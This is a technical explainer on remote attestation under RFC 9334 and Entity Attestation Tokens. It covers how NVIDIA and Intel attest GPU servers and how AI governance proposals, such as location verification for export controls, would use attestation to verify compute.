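# Remote attestation under RFC 9334 and its use in verifying AI compute

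## What is remote attestation, and how does RFC 9334 divide the work?

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed information about its hardware and software. A bank might require it before its servers transact with another system, and a hospital might require it of any computer that requests patient records. Proposals for governing AI would use it to check which chips a data centre holds and what those chips are running. In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It gave the field a common vocabulary by splitting attestation into seven roles and naming the messages that pass between them.

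If someone asks a computer which operating system it runs, that operating system produces the answer. An attacker who has replaced the system can make the replacement send the reply the original would have sent. Attestation therefore assigns reporting to a part of the machine that the software under examination cannot alter, and gives that part a signing key the software cannot reach.

A measurement is usually a hash, a short, fixed-length number computed from a piece of code or data. The same input always yields the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash, so a hash identifies a program without containing it. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that holder and has not changed since. Firmware is the low-level software that starts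 and runs a device's hardware before any operating system loads. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change. The root of trust is the component that a checker has to trust without Evidence, because no lower component measures it.

RFC 9334 distinguishes the Attesting Environment, which takes measurements, from the Target Environment, which is measured. The division does not always follow the boundaries of a chip. For example, a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip common in ordinary computers, does not gather measurements itself, so the Attesting Environment consists of the chip and the component that supplies its measurements.

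### The roles

In one of the RFC's use cases, a manufacturer sells devices that contain a machine learning model and wants to stop attackers, possibly including the customer, from seeing the model's details. The model can be stored encrypted on the device. A protected environment in the device goes through attestation with a service that the manufacturer runs, and if the device passes, the service releases the decryption key.

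The device whose state is in question has the role of Attester. Its Attesting Environment collects Claims, each an asserted fact such as a firmware version, and signs them. The signed set is called Evidence, which goes to the Verifier.

To assess Evidence, the Verifier also needs assurance that the signing key belongs to a sound device, and it needs the values such a device should report. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, provides an Endorsement, a signed statement vouching for the device's ability to measure and sign. This might be a certificate in which the manufacturer signs a public key whose private half exists only inside the device's hardware. A Reference Value Provider, also typically a manufacturer, supplies the expected measurements, called Reference Values. The Verifier checks the Evidence against the Endorsement and Reference Values under rules set by its owner, then issues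 a signed finding called the Attestation Result. The key server, which is the Relying Party, applies its own rules to that result and either releases or withholds the key.

The RFC defines each role by what it consumes and produces. For the model-key case, the RFC names only the Attester and the Relying Party, so the other entries in the second column are one plausible way to fill the remaining roles.

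| Role | In the model-key case | Consumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The customer's device | None of the RFC's messages | Evidence |
| Verifier | A checking service | Evidence, Endorsements, Reference Values, Appraisal Policy for Evidence | Attestation Results |
| Relying Party | The server that holds the key | Attestation Results, Appraisal Policy for Attestation Results | No message; it acts on the result |
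| Endorser | The maker of the device or its chip | None | Endorsements |
| Reference Value Provider | The maker of the firmware | None | Reference Values |
| Verifier Owner | The checking service's administrator | None | Appraisal Policy for Evidence |
| Relying Party Owner | The key server's administrator | None | Appraisal Policy for Attestation Results |

One organisation may hold several roles. Here the manufacturer could hold every role except Attester. The customer owns the device but would then set no policy and supply no Reference Values.

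RFC 9334 does not clearly distinguish Endorsements from Reference Values, as Sardar (2023) complained in *RFC Errata* the month the RFC came out. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) distinguishes them more clearly. Evidence and Endorsements both describe the actual state of one device, with a single value for each Claim, while Reference Values describe acceptable or unacceptable states and may list many values for the same Claim. For example, Evidence might report that the firmware has hash H, an Endorsement might state which security features the chip has, and the Reference Values might list H among five acceptable hashes. By October 2026 the IETF had approved this draft but not yet announced it as an RFC. Where the draft and RFC 9334 differ on these messages, the draft takes precedence.

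Endorsements can also go out of date. Thaler and colleagues describe an Endorser that states that a device whose firmware has hash H is trusted, then states the opposite about the same hash after someone finds a vulnerability in that firmware. Both statements carry valid signatures, so a party that relays Endorsements could pass on the old one and withhold the new one. An expiry date does not prevent this until the old Endorsement expires. The Verifier needs a reliable source for the current set of Endorsements, or a separate notice of revocation.

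A machine may also have several Endorsers, such as one for the hardware and another for the operating system. The Verifier's policy has to state which Endorser may vouch for which part. If the Verifier identified Endorsers from the Evidence alone, the Attester would be choosing who vouches for it.

### Two separate decisions

The procedure has two appraisals. In the appraisal of Evidence, the Verifier checks the signature and compares the Claims with the Reference Values. Its policy can require that a value equal the reference, fall within a range, belong to a set, or agree with another Claim. In the appraisal of Attestation Results, the Relying Party decides how to act on the Verifier's result, which may be a bare yes or no or a fuller set of Claims. By default, the Relying Party treats the Attester as non-compliant until an authentic result satisfies the Relying Party's policy.

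The split is practical because Evidence tends to be specific to a device and its vendor. Without it, a key server that dealt with ten hardware makers would have to parse ten kinds of Evidence and keep ten sets of Reference Values up to date. A Verifier can do that work once and issue its findings in a vendor-neutral form, so the server needs a trust relationship only with the Verifier.

That concentrates the risk in the Verifier. RFC 9334 therefore lets an Attester or a Relying Party require the Verifier to pass attestation first. Sardar objected that this is recursive, because another Verifier must then assess the first one. In practice, somebody has to configure a starting point by hand, usually by storing a public key that the machine will accept without further proof. The RFC calls such a key a trust anchor.

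The two decisions can differ. A company may find that a laptop is healthy and still keep it off the network because the company does not own it. A key server could likewise refuse a sound device that the manufacturer has no record of selling. RFC 9334 distinguishes trust, "a choice one makes about another system," from trustworthiness, a quality of that system which can inform the choice. An Attestation Result bears on trustworthiness. The decision to release the key is an act of trust, and the Relying Party's owner is responsible for the policy behind it.

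A positive result does not mean that the software is safe. The RFC refers to systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". If the Reference Values include a firmware release with an undiscovered flaw, a device running that release will pass.

### Layers and composite devices

Computers start in stages, so a single measurement rarely covers a whole machine. The RFC's example starts with a BIOS (the first firmware to run) in read-only memory, followed by a bootloader and then the kernel (the core of the operating system). The BIOS measures the bootloader before the bootloader runs. The bootloader then becomes an Attesting Environment itself and measures the kernel before starting it. The final Evidence contains one set of Claims about the bootloader, signed by the BIOS, and another about the kernel, signed by the bootloader. The kernel could then measure an application and add a third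 set.

The order matters because the bootloader chooses which kernel to start. The bootloader must not be able to change the Claims about itself, so the BIOS either signs those Claims or stores them where later software cannot change them. A Verifier can then assess the layers in the order they started. If an attacker has modified the bootloader, its hash no longer matches the Reference Values, and the Verifier cannot rely on what the bootloader reports about the kernel.

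Thaler and colleagues describe the chain of signatures in DICE, an attestation design from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. A key belonging to the firmware signs the state of the operating system, and a hardware key in read-only memory signs the state of the firmware. A vendor key signs the description of the hardware, and the Verifier looks up that key among its trust anchors. No lower layer can measure the hardware, so the Verifier relies on the vendor's Endorsement.

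Layering occurs within one Attester, whereas a composite device contains several Attesters, and a Verifier must judge all of them to judge the whole device. The RFC's example is a large network router with a chassis and many slots. Each slot measures its own boot process and produces its own Evidence, but only the main slot can communicate with the outside. As lead Attester, the main slot collects the Evidence from the other slots, adds Evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends the package to the Verifier. The same arrangement can repeat at a larger scale, with several routers linked as one logical unit behind a main router.

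A lead Attester may also contain its own Verifier, which appraises the other parts internally. The lead Attester can then send findings about those parts to an outside party. If that party receives only the findings, it relies on the lead Attester's appraisal as well as its measurements.

### Passport and background check

The RFC describes two ways the Verifier's finding can reach the Relying Party. In the passport model, the Attester sends its Evidence to the Verifier, gets back an Attestation Result, and presents it to the Relying Party. The Attester can keep the result and show it to several Relying Parties. In the background-check model, the Attester gives its Evidence to the Relying Party, which forwards it to the Verifier and receives the result directly, as an employer might contact a former employer about an applicant.

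In a background check, the device would ask the key server for the decryption key. The server replies with a random number and a request for Evidence, and the device signs its Claims together with that number. The server forwards this Evidence to the Verifier without interpreting it, then applies its own policy to the Verifier's finding to decide whether to release the key. Under the passport model, the device would get the finding from the Verifier first and then present it to the key server.

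The passport and background-check routes differ in what they reveal. A passport can keep the Evidence between the Attester and the Verifier, so that the Relying Party sees only the result and any extra Claims the Attester chooses to add. Whether it does depends on the protocol. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) describes a passport sequence in which the Attester sends the Relying Party its Evidence along with the result. In a background check, the Evidence always passes through the Relying Party, which may be able to read it unless the Attester has encrypted it for the Verifier. The Verifier also learns which Relying Party is asking about which device, whereas a Verifier that issues passports need not learn where the holders present them.

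This disclosure can be harmful because Evidence may contain personal data and often shows exactly which firmware a machine runs. If that version has known vulnerabilities, an attacker who sees the Evidence can target them.

A common format matters most for Attestation Results, because Relying Parties have to read them in both the passport and background-check models. In a background check, the Relying Party can forward Evidence without understanding its format. The passport model lets a device keep using a stored result while the Verifier is offline, as long as the Relying Party considers the result recent enough. A device can use both models at once, for instance one to join a network and the other to fetch confidential data. The Verifier and the Relying Party may also share a machine, in which case they need no protocol between them.

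### Freshness

The signature on old Evidence remains valid, so a device could pass attestation in March, receive malicious firmware in April, and send the March Evidence again in May. The RFC lists three ways to guard against such replays.

With trustworthy, synchronised clocks, the Attester includes a signed timestamp. The Verifier checks that

t(check) − t(sign) < threshold,

where the threshold allows for the largest permitted disagreement between the two clocks. The trouble is the clock. In many TEEs the only clock available lies outside the protected area, where the TEE cannot rely on it. Sardar wrote in 2023 that no commercially available TEE provided a trusted one.

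A nonce avoids the need for a clock in the Attester. The Verifier sends an unpredictable number, and the Attester signs it together with the Claims. Since nobody could have known the number earlier, the signature must be later than the request, and the Verifier can measure the delay entirely on its own clock:

t(check) − t(nonce sent) < threshold.

This dates the signature. It does not date the measurement, because a device may take its measurements at start-up, store them, and sign them when a request arrives. Suppose that a device booted nine days ago and answers a nonce within two seconds. The Evidence passes a ten-second test, yet the values in it are nine days old. To bound their age, the Verifier needs the Attester to report how long before signing it took them, and can then check that

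[t(check) − t(nonce sent)] + [t(sign) − t(measure)] < threshold.

The first bracket is measured on the Verifier's clock and the second on the Attester's, so the clocks don't have to agree. The sum is never less than the true age, because the Attester signed after the Verifier sent the nonce. But the Attester reports the second bracket itself, so the test is only as reliable as that report.

Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues distinguish boot-time integrity, which covers the start-up sequence, from runtime integrity, which covers the applications, kernel modules and settings in use afterwards. Evidence about boot does not describe a program loaded an hour later, even if the Evidence was signed recently. A protocol can make Evidence more current by having the Attester discard stored Claims and measure again when it receives a nonce, or by supplying the nonce before a reboot so that the nonce appears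 with the measurements taken after the reboot.

The third option is an epoch identifier, a value that a distributor with a clock periodically broadcasts to everyone. Each Attester puts the latest value into its Evidence. Many machines can use the same identifier many times, so the Verifier does not have to remember a separate nonce for every outstanding request. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) compares these broadcasts to the ticks of a clock carried over the internet. They reach distant receivers later than near ones, so a Verifier has to accept a window of recent values. The draft includes a variant for cloud Verifiers that run on many servers. This variant is a timestamp, authenticated with a key that the servers share, which fits within 64 bytes and lets any server check a challenge that another one issued.

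With epoch identifiers, an attacker who delays the broadcasts to a Verifier can make it accept Evidence from a past epoch as current. RFC 9334 states that a transport able to detect lost or reordered messages does not prevent this. None of the three methods rules out a change in the machine's state immediately after the Attester signs.

### The status of RFC 9334

RFC 9334 is an Informational document that represents IETF consensus but is not on the Standards Track, the IETF's series for protocol specifications. It is neutral between processor architectures, kinds of Claim and protocols. It defines no wire protocol (the exact bytes two machines exchange), so two products can both match its roles and still be unable to read each other's messages. Birkholz and colleagues add that their security considerations are in effect requirements on whatever people build from the architecture, and that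 nobody can tell whether those requirements are met without a specific design. Describing a product in the RFC's terms therefore explains how its parts relate, but gives little information about how well they resist attack.

Other documents define the message formats. In April 2025 the IETF standardised the Entity Attestation Token, a format for Evidence and Attestation Results, in RFC 9711. *RFC 9999 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (RFC Editor, 2026) announced a standards-track envelope in July 2026 that can carry any of the architecture's messages over existing protocols. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) specifies a format for Endorsements and Reference Values, which was still in the working group's last call in November 2026. The group is not developing a format for appraisal policies, which its charter,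 reproduced in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, places out of scope. Two Verifiers can therefore follow the architecture correctly and still reach opposite findings from identical Evidence.

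## How does an AI server report what it is running?

Suppose a company rents a server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. The company keeps its model encrypted, and its key server will release the decryption key only if the rented server passes attestation. The model will run in a confidential virtual machine, a virtual machine inside a TEE, so the server's operator should be unable to read the model. Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

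The GPUs depend on that virtual machine. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service attests such servers, describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE, because the processor's TEE must manage the encrypted channel to the GPU and the data that crosses it. The key server therefore needs findings about the processor, the virtual machine and all eight GPUs.

### The Entity Attestation Token

The key server can receive these findings as an Entity Attestation Token (EAT). *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (RFC 9711; Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines the token as a signed set of Claims written in JSON, a text format of names and values, or CBOR, a compact binary format. A JSON token identifies each Claim by name, while a CBOR token uses a number, such as 263 for debug status.

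Here is an invented Attestation Result for a server with one GPU, without the signature that would surround it:

```
{
  "eat_profile": "https://example.com/server/1",
  "eat_nonce": "q7Zt1xV9bK3mW5sR",
  "ueid": "AR3mZ8kQw1N5vYt7LcB2xHo",
  "oemid": 32473,
  "hwmodel": "x9Kd",
  "uptime": 777600,
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
  "measres": [["boot-check",
      [["firmware", "success"], ["driver", "fail"]]]],
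  "submods": { "gpu-0": { "dbgstat": "enabled" } }
}
```

The first line identifies the profile, a document that sets the rules for this kind of token. The nonce must have at least 64 bits of entropy, so an attacker would have to guess among at least 2^64 equally likely values. The sixteen characters here encode 96 random bits. The ueid is a permanent serial number that should be unique to the device. The oemid identifies the hardware's manufacturer and hwmodel identifies one of that manufacturer's products, so it may appear only alongside oemid. The uptime is 777,600 seconds, or nine days, so any measurement taken at start-up is nine days old.

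The dbgstat Claim describes debug facilities, which let someone inspect or alter the memory of a running device and so can defeat its isolation. It has five levels:

| Level | Number in CBOR | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| enabled | 0 | At least one debug facility is on, even if only the manufacturer's diagnostics |
| disabled | 1 | All are off now, though some may have been on earlier |
| disabled-since-boot | 2 | All have been off since the device started |
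| disabled-permanently | 3 | As above, and only the manufacturer can turn any on |
| disabled-fully-and-permanently | 4 | Nobody can turn any on |

The measres Claim contains the outcomes of comparisons with Reference Values. In the example, the firmware matched and the driver did not. The other possible outcomes are that the comparison did not run and that the measurement was absent. A related Claim, measurements, contains the data to be compared, such as file hashes. Software on the device produces this data. A Verifier can receive the measurements Claim in Evidence and issue measres in its result.

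The last line describes a submodule, a part of the device with its own Claims. Submodules do not inherit the device's Claims, so the server's debug status does not apply to the GPU, whose debug facilities are on. A submodule without its own key appears as plain Claims under the outer signature, as here. One with a key can supply a complete signed token, nested inside the outer token. Nesting prevents an attacker from replacing a bad component's token with a good one from another machine, which would be possible if the two tokens were sent side by side. The outer token can also carry just a hash of a submodule's Claims. The Claims are then sent outside the token, and the two together form a detached EAT bundle.

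An EAT may also include a location Claim, which gives the latitude and longitude and, optionally, the time of the position fix. The device may have stored the position hours before signing. The signature shows which device reported the position, but not whether the position is correct.

RFC 9711 does not require any particular Claim in every Entity Attestation Token (EAT), and receivers normally ignore Claims they do not recognise. Senders can also choose among encodings, signature algorithms and ways to identify keys, so two products can both produce valid EATs and still be unable to process each other's tokens. A full profile removes those choices, so the receiver can decode, verify and check the freshness of every token from a compliant sender. Anyone can write a profile without registering it.

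"The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)" sets no minimum level of security. One device may keep its signing key in a dedicated security chip and another only in software. Their tokens can look alike, so the Verifier has to learn the difference from Endorsements.

### Evidence from the components

An AI server also contains network cards, drives and switches, each with firmware that an attacker might replace. Many data-centre components answer attestation requests through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by the industry body DMTF. The requester fetches the component's certificate chain and sends a nonce with a request for measurements. The component replies with its measurements and a signature over the exchange.

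What that signature covers depends on the SPDM version. In SPDM 1.0 and 1.1, it does not cover the opening negotiation, where the two sides agree on the protocol version and algorithms (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, 2026). A Verifier that needs the signature to cover this negotiation must require version 1.2 or later. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists version 1.1 for several of its network cards and for the NVLink 6 switch chip.

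A component also needs a root of trust to take the first measurement and protect the signing key. Caliptra is an open-source design for one, begun by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Chip makers can build it into a processor or accelerator, where it measures firmware at start-up and derives keys using DICE. Outsiders can inspect the design, but they cannot tell from it whether a finished chip matches.

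The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, has written a common format for the Evidence. Its *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* defines a CBOR token that a chip, drive or accelerator can send over SPDM or another protocol. The token has four mandatory Claims: the nonce, the debug status, the profile identifier and the measurements. The ueid, manufacturer and model are optional, and the profile describes its optional Claims as typically non-verifiable. The device signs the token with ES384, an elliptic-curve signature on the P-384 curve with the SHA-384 hash, and includes the certificate for the signing key.

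The measurements Claim lists the component's parts. A firmware entry can include the version, a security version number and a hash. A hardware entry can include a hash of the fuse settings, which the manufacturer burns permanently into the silicon. These entries use the same data structure as the Reference Values in a Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), so a Verifier can compare the two entry by entry. An optional Claim gives the manifest's address. Because the Attester supplies that address, the Verifier still has to check that the manifest carries a signature it trusts.

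The OCP profile is labeled Version 1.0 but relies on CoRIM, which is still a draft. Manufacturers already use CoRIM. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* follows draft 06 and warns that this may change once the specification is final. OCP also plans separate profiles, each with its own identifier, for quantum-resistant signatures.

The Open Compute Project's sample token labels debug value 2 as "disabled", but in RFC 9711 that value means disabled since boot. The sample and the profile text identify the signature algorithm by the number −51, while Sun and colleagues use −35 for ES384. Software that accepts only one of these algorithm numbers would reject tokens that carry the other.

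### One request for eight GPUs

NVIDIA's GPUs supply SPDM measurements as their Evidence, and the EAT appears only in the Verifier's reply. First, client software on the rented server obtains a nonce and passes it to the GPU driver. According to a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver then asks a processor on the GPU for signed measurements, after which the client requests the GPU's certificate. The client repeats this for all eight GPUs. It also collects a TDX quote, a signed statement from the Intel processor that includes a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents and four registers for later measurements.

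The client sends the quote and the eight GPU reports to Intel Trust Authority in one request, which can hold reports from at most eight GPUs. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, NRAS validates each GPU's certificate chain and verifies the signature and nonce on its report. It then fetches two reference manifests, one for the driver and one for the GPU's firmware, and checks their signatures and version numbers before comparing their measurements with those in the report. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a separate service that gives the current status of device certificates, so NRAS can reject any that NVIDIA has revoked. The service's response also includes a nonce, which prevents someone from replaying an old "good" status.

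The manifests come from NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service. NVIDIA generates them when it builds each driver and firmware release. They cover the GPU's hardware configuration, firmware, initialisation and runtime states, the driver microcode that runs on the GPU, and some signed proprietary data. They do not cover the AI model or the program that trains or runs it. A GPU that passes the check is a genuine product with approved firmware, but it could be training a model, running one for users or sitting idle. Only the virtual machine's measurements can show which program is running, and they include the program only if something on the server measured it.

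NVIDIA returns its findings as a detached EAT bundle. The overall token contains the nonce, a hash of each GPU's Claims, and a single true-or-false result for the whole request. Each GPU has its own set of roughly thirty Claims, including its model, serial number, driver version and debug status, with a separate result for most checks. If the overall result is false, the key server can therefore distinguish a wrong nonce on the third GPU from a missing manifest for the sixth. If someone alters a GPU's Claims afterwards, their hash no longer matches the one in the overall token.

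A program written from RFC 9711 alone would misread parts of this bundle. NVIDIA reduces the RFC's five debug levels to "enabled" and "disabled", so the key server cannot tell whether debugging was on earlier. NVIDIA's measres Claim is a single word, while the RFC specifies a list of comparisons, and its secure-boot Claim, secboot, is not in the RFC. Intel's sample bundle includes a ueid of 48 digits, although the RFC allows at most 44 characters in JSON. The documentation can also be out of date. NVIDIA defines one Claim as true for Ampere or Hopper GPUs, but in Intel's sample it is also true for the newer Blackwell GPUs.

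NRAS can also return different results for the same Evidence when its policy changes. Until December 2024, a GPU with a pre-release driver passed even though NVIDIA had marked the certificate on that driver's manifest as on hold. NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025) records that such drivers now fail unless the client opts in when submitting the request. The party being examined may run the client, so a key server meant to exclude pre-release drivers should check for the warning Claim that accompanies a held certificate.

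Intel checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's token, copies the GPU Claims into its own token beside the TDX Claims, and signs the whole. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token. A customer can avoid the call to NRAS with a local verifier, but this still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status. In the terms of RFC 9334, the roles fall as follows:

| Part of the exchange | Role |
|---|---|
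| Virtual machine and its processor, eight GPUs | Attesters in a composite device |
| Intel and NVIDIA, when they certify device keys | Endorsers |
| NVIDIA's RIM service | Reference Value Provider for the GPUs |
| NVIDIA's certificate-status service | Supports the Endorser and Reference Value Provider by identifying revoked certificates |
| NRAS | Verifier for the GPUs |
| Intel Trust Authority | Verifier for the processor's TEE, and a consumer of NRAS's result |
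| The company's key server | Relying Party |

NVIDIA is the Endorser, Reference Value Provider and Verifier for the GPUs. It runs the Verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), in an attested enclave, which can give outsiders some assurance about the Verifier's software. NRAS also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, so NVIDIA can learn which of its chips request attestation and from which addresses.

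### Joining the processor, virtual machine and GPU results

Intel's token has one section for TDX and another for the GPUs. Other Verifiers arrange their results differently, so a company that uses several clouds would have to write its key-release policy separately for each format. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their proposal, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), defines a token with one overall status and separate submodules for the processor's TEE, the virtual machine and each GPU.

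Under the draft, the Relying Party should release a secret only when the Verifier has found every component trustworthy and has established that they belong together. If seven GPUs pass and the eighth fails, the company withholds the key from the whole server, because the profile has no way to express partial trust. A Claim records whether the components are "provably bound to each other", with the values true, false and unknown. Checking each component individually does not establish this, since eight sound GPUs in another building would also pass. The draft makes the Claim optional and does not specify how a Verifier should establish the binding.

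If every check passes, the key server encrypts the model key with a temporary public key from the token. The virtual machine holds the matching private key, so the cloud operator can relay the encrypted key without reading it. A company can use existing software instead of writing its own key server. NVIDIA suggests Trustee, a combined verifier and broker that can query NRAS and release secrets under the company's policies.

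The sample token in the draft shows why a key server may need to read beyond the overall status. The overall status is "affirming", the favourable one, but the processor's submodule lists its security patch level as "OutOfDate" and cites two Intel security advisories. The GPU's submodule lists two sets of measurements, for the fuses and some firmware, that had no matching entry in the manifests. The sample is only an illustration, but a Verifier whose policy tolerates such gaps could issue a similar token. A company with a stricter patching policy would have to check the submodules' Claims.

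Kostal and colleagues also assume that the hardware stays fixed after deployment. Their result describes the server only as it was when the client collected the Evidence, but the sample token remains valid for eight hours. If an operator added a GPU in the second hour, the token would not change. The platform must therefore block such additions, and any permitted change requires a new attestation of the whole server.

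Another assumption is that each GPU keeps the released secrets inside its own protected environment and does not share confidential data directly with other GPUs over links such as NVLink. This is restrictive for large models, which operators commonly split across GPUs that exchange intermediate results over these links. NVIDIA can attest the switch chips that carry this traffic, and its GPU Claims include an optional list of each GPU's connections to those switches. But the joint profile has no submodule for a switch, so it does not cover eight GPUs working on one model in this way.

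The latest version of the profile dates from 19 July 2026 and expires on 20 January 2027. It is an individual submission, which any engineer can make, and the IETF has not endorsed it. How to report the overall status is also unsettled, though Kostal and colleagues currently prefer to report the lowest status among the components, according to a note in the text. Between May and July, they replaced the Azure prefix on most virtual-machine Claims with a general one, which would make it easier for other clouds to adopt the format. The May version also had a Claim for the hash of an Azure policy, which tied it more closely to Azure.

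In September 2026, Sun and colleagues, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, proposed a different format that combines Evidence before any Verifier assesses it. A server's root of trust signs one token containing its own measurements and a hash of the Evidence from each component. The components' original signed reports accompany the token in a detached bundle, and all of them must contain the same nonce. Software that the Verifier does not trust can collect the reports because it cannot forge either layer of signatures. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a token for a GPU or network card assigned to a confidential virtual machine, which the bundle can also carry.

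The collecting software could still leave out a GPU or give it the wrong label. To detect this, the Verifier needs a separate, trusted list of the components the server should contain, with the identity of each. Sun and colleagues state that, even with this list, their format does not prove which physical slot a component occupies or prevent an attacker from relaying messages to a component elsewhere.

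## How would AI governance proposals use attestation to verify compute?

A company can use current attestation tokens to check that a server's chips are genuine and run approved firmware before it releases a model key. A regulator enforcing export rules wants to know whether the chips are still in the country they were exported to, such as Malaysia. Under a treaty limiting AI training, a government would want to know which models another country's chips had trained and how many operations the training took. The standard Claims provide little of the information that the regulator or the government would need.

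| Question | Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711) | Mandatory Claims in the Open Compute Project profile | NVIDIA's GPU Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip in an approved state? | Measurements, debug status | Measurements, debug status | Firmware and driver checks, debug status |
| Where is it? | A location Claim, which the device fills in | None | None |
| What did it run? | Measurements, if something measured the program | Firmware and hardware settings only | Firmware and driver only |
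| How much computing did it do? | None; uptime gives only the time since start-up | None | None |

RFC 9711 allows new Claims, so anyone writing a token profile could add one for the number of operations. The number would be only as reliable as the counter that produced it, and building that counter is harder than adding the Claim.

Proposals to fill these gaps are often called hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or around AI chips that help verify or enforce rules on the chips' use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts network cards and switches as part of the hardware. It adds that some mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers, because they can use existing secure boot and TEEs. These proposals divide roles as RFC 9334 does, though they don't use it as their framework.

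### Location

The delay in answering a nonce, which shows how recent a signature is, also limits how far away the signer can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond and have to go there and back, so

distance ≤ 200 km/ms × delay ÷ 2.

A reply that arrives after 10 ms comes from at most 1,000 km away. The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables take detours and every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 100 km to the estimate. A short delay proves that the chip is within a certain area, but a long delay doesn't prove that it has left, because the owner can hold back the reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make it look nearer. Radio links and hollow-core fibre carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a Verifier that suspects the owner of using them should raise the limit to 1,500 km for the same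 reply.

Whether that is precise enough depends on how far the server is from the country to be ruled out. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the closest part of mainland China, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Singapore rules China out even with the wider limit. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in well under 2 ms to rule China out. With several servers in known places, the Verifier can draw a circle around each and narrow the chip's position to the area where the circles overlap.

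All of this assumes that the signing key cannot leave the chip. If the owner could copy the key to a computer beside the Verifier's server, that computer could answer in place of the chip.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location partly from network delay. The customer installs an agent, a small program, on each server to send data about the GPUs to NVIDIA. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the agent would combine this data with the time its messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers to estimate which country a chip is in. When NVIDIA announced the software in 2025, it called the service opt-in and read-only and said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. China's internet regulator had summoned the company that July over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips.

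The service also checks each GPU's firmware through the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, daily or on demand. NVIDIA says that GPUs provide signatures for this integrity check, but does not say that they sign the timed messages. If the agent answers those messages by itself, the delay indicates the location of the computer running the agent, so the Verifier needs separate evidence that the GPU is in that computer. The integrity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips but does not attest them. Hopper chips include the H100 and H200, over which US prosecutors have brought smuggling cases.

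On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The software then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that NVIDIA gave no start date. It also cited an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location accuracy is about 20 miles at best. For a method based on delay alone, 20 miles corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond in fibre, so the method would need a server very close to the GPUs.

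NVIDIA's customers would use the findings in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. The GPU and its host are the Attester, NVIDIA is both Endorser and Verifier, and BIS is the Relying Party. This resembles the passport model, since the customer gets the finding from NVIDIA and presents it to BIS. Under this arrangement, NVIDIA vouches for the location of chips it sold. If a chip never responds, there is no location finding, and someone has to go and look for it. NVIDIA plans to continue its inspections at customers' sites.

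Some buyers have a reason to cooperate. In November 2026, BIS began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that the company would adopt the software if that helped it get approval. O'Gara and colleagues argue more broadly that if the US government could rely on location reports, it might not need to extend export controls to every country that smugglers pass through. They also discuss disabling chips that turn up in a prohibited country, which is enforcement and requires much more than a signed reply.

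The Chip Security Act was introduced in the US Congress in May 2025. As drafted, it would require a mechanism for tracking chips through site inspections, company attestations or location pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company attestation here appears to mean a firm's statement about its chips, in which case a seller could comply without remote attestation. The strictest option is the location ping, in which the GPU signals its location when it comes online.

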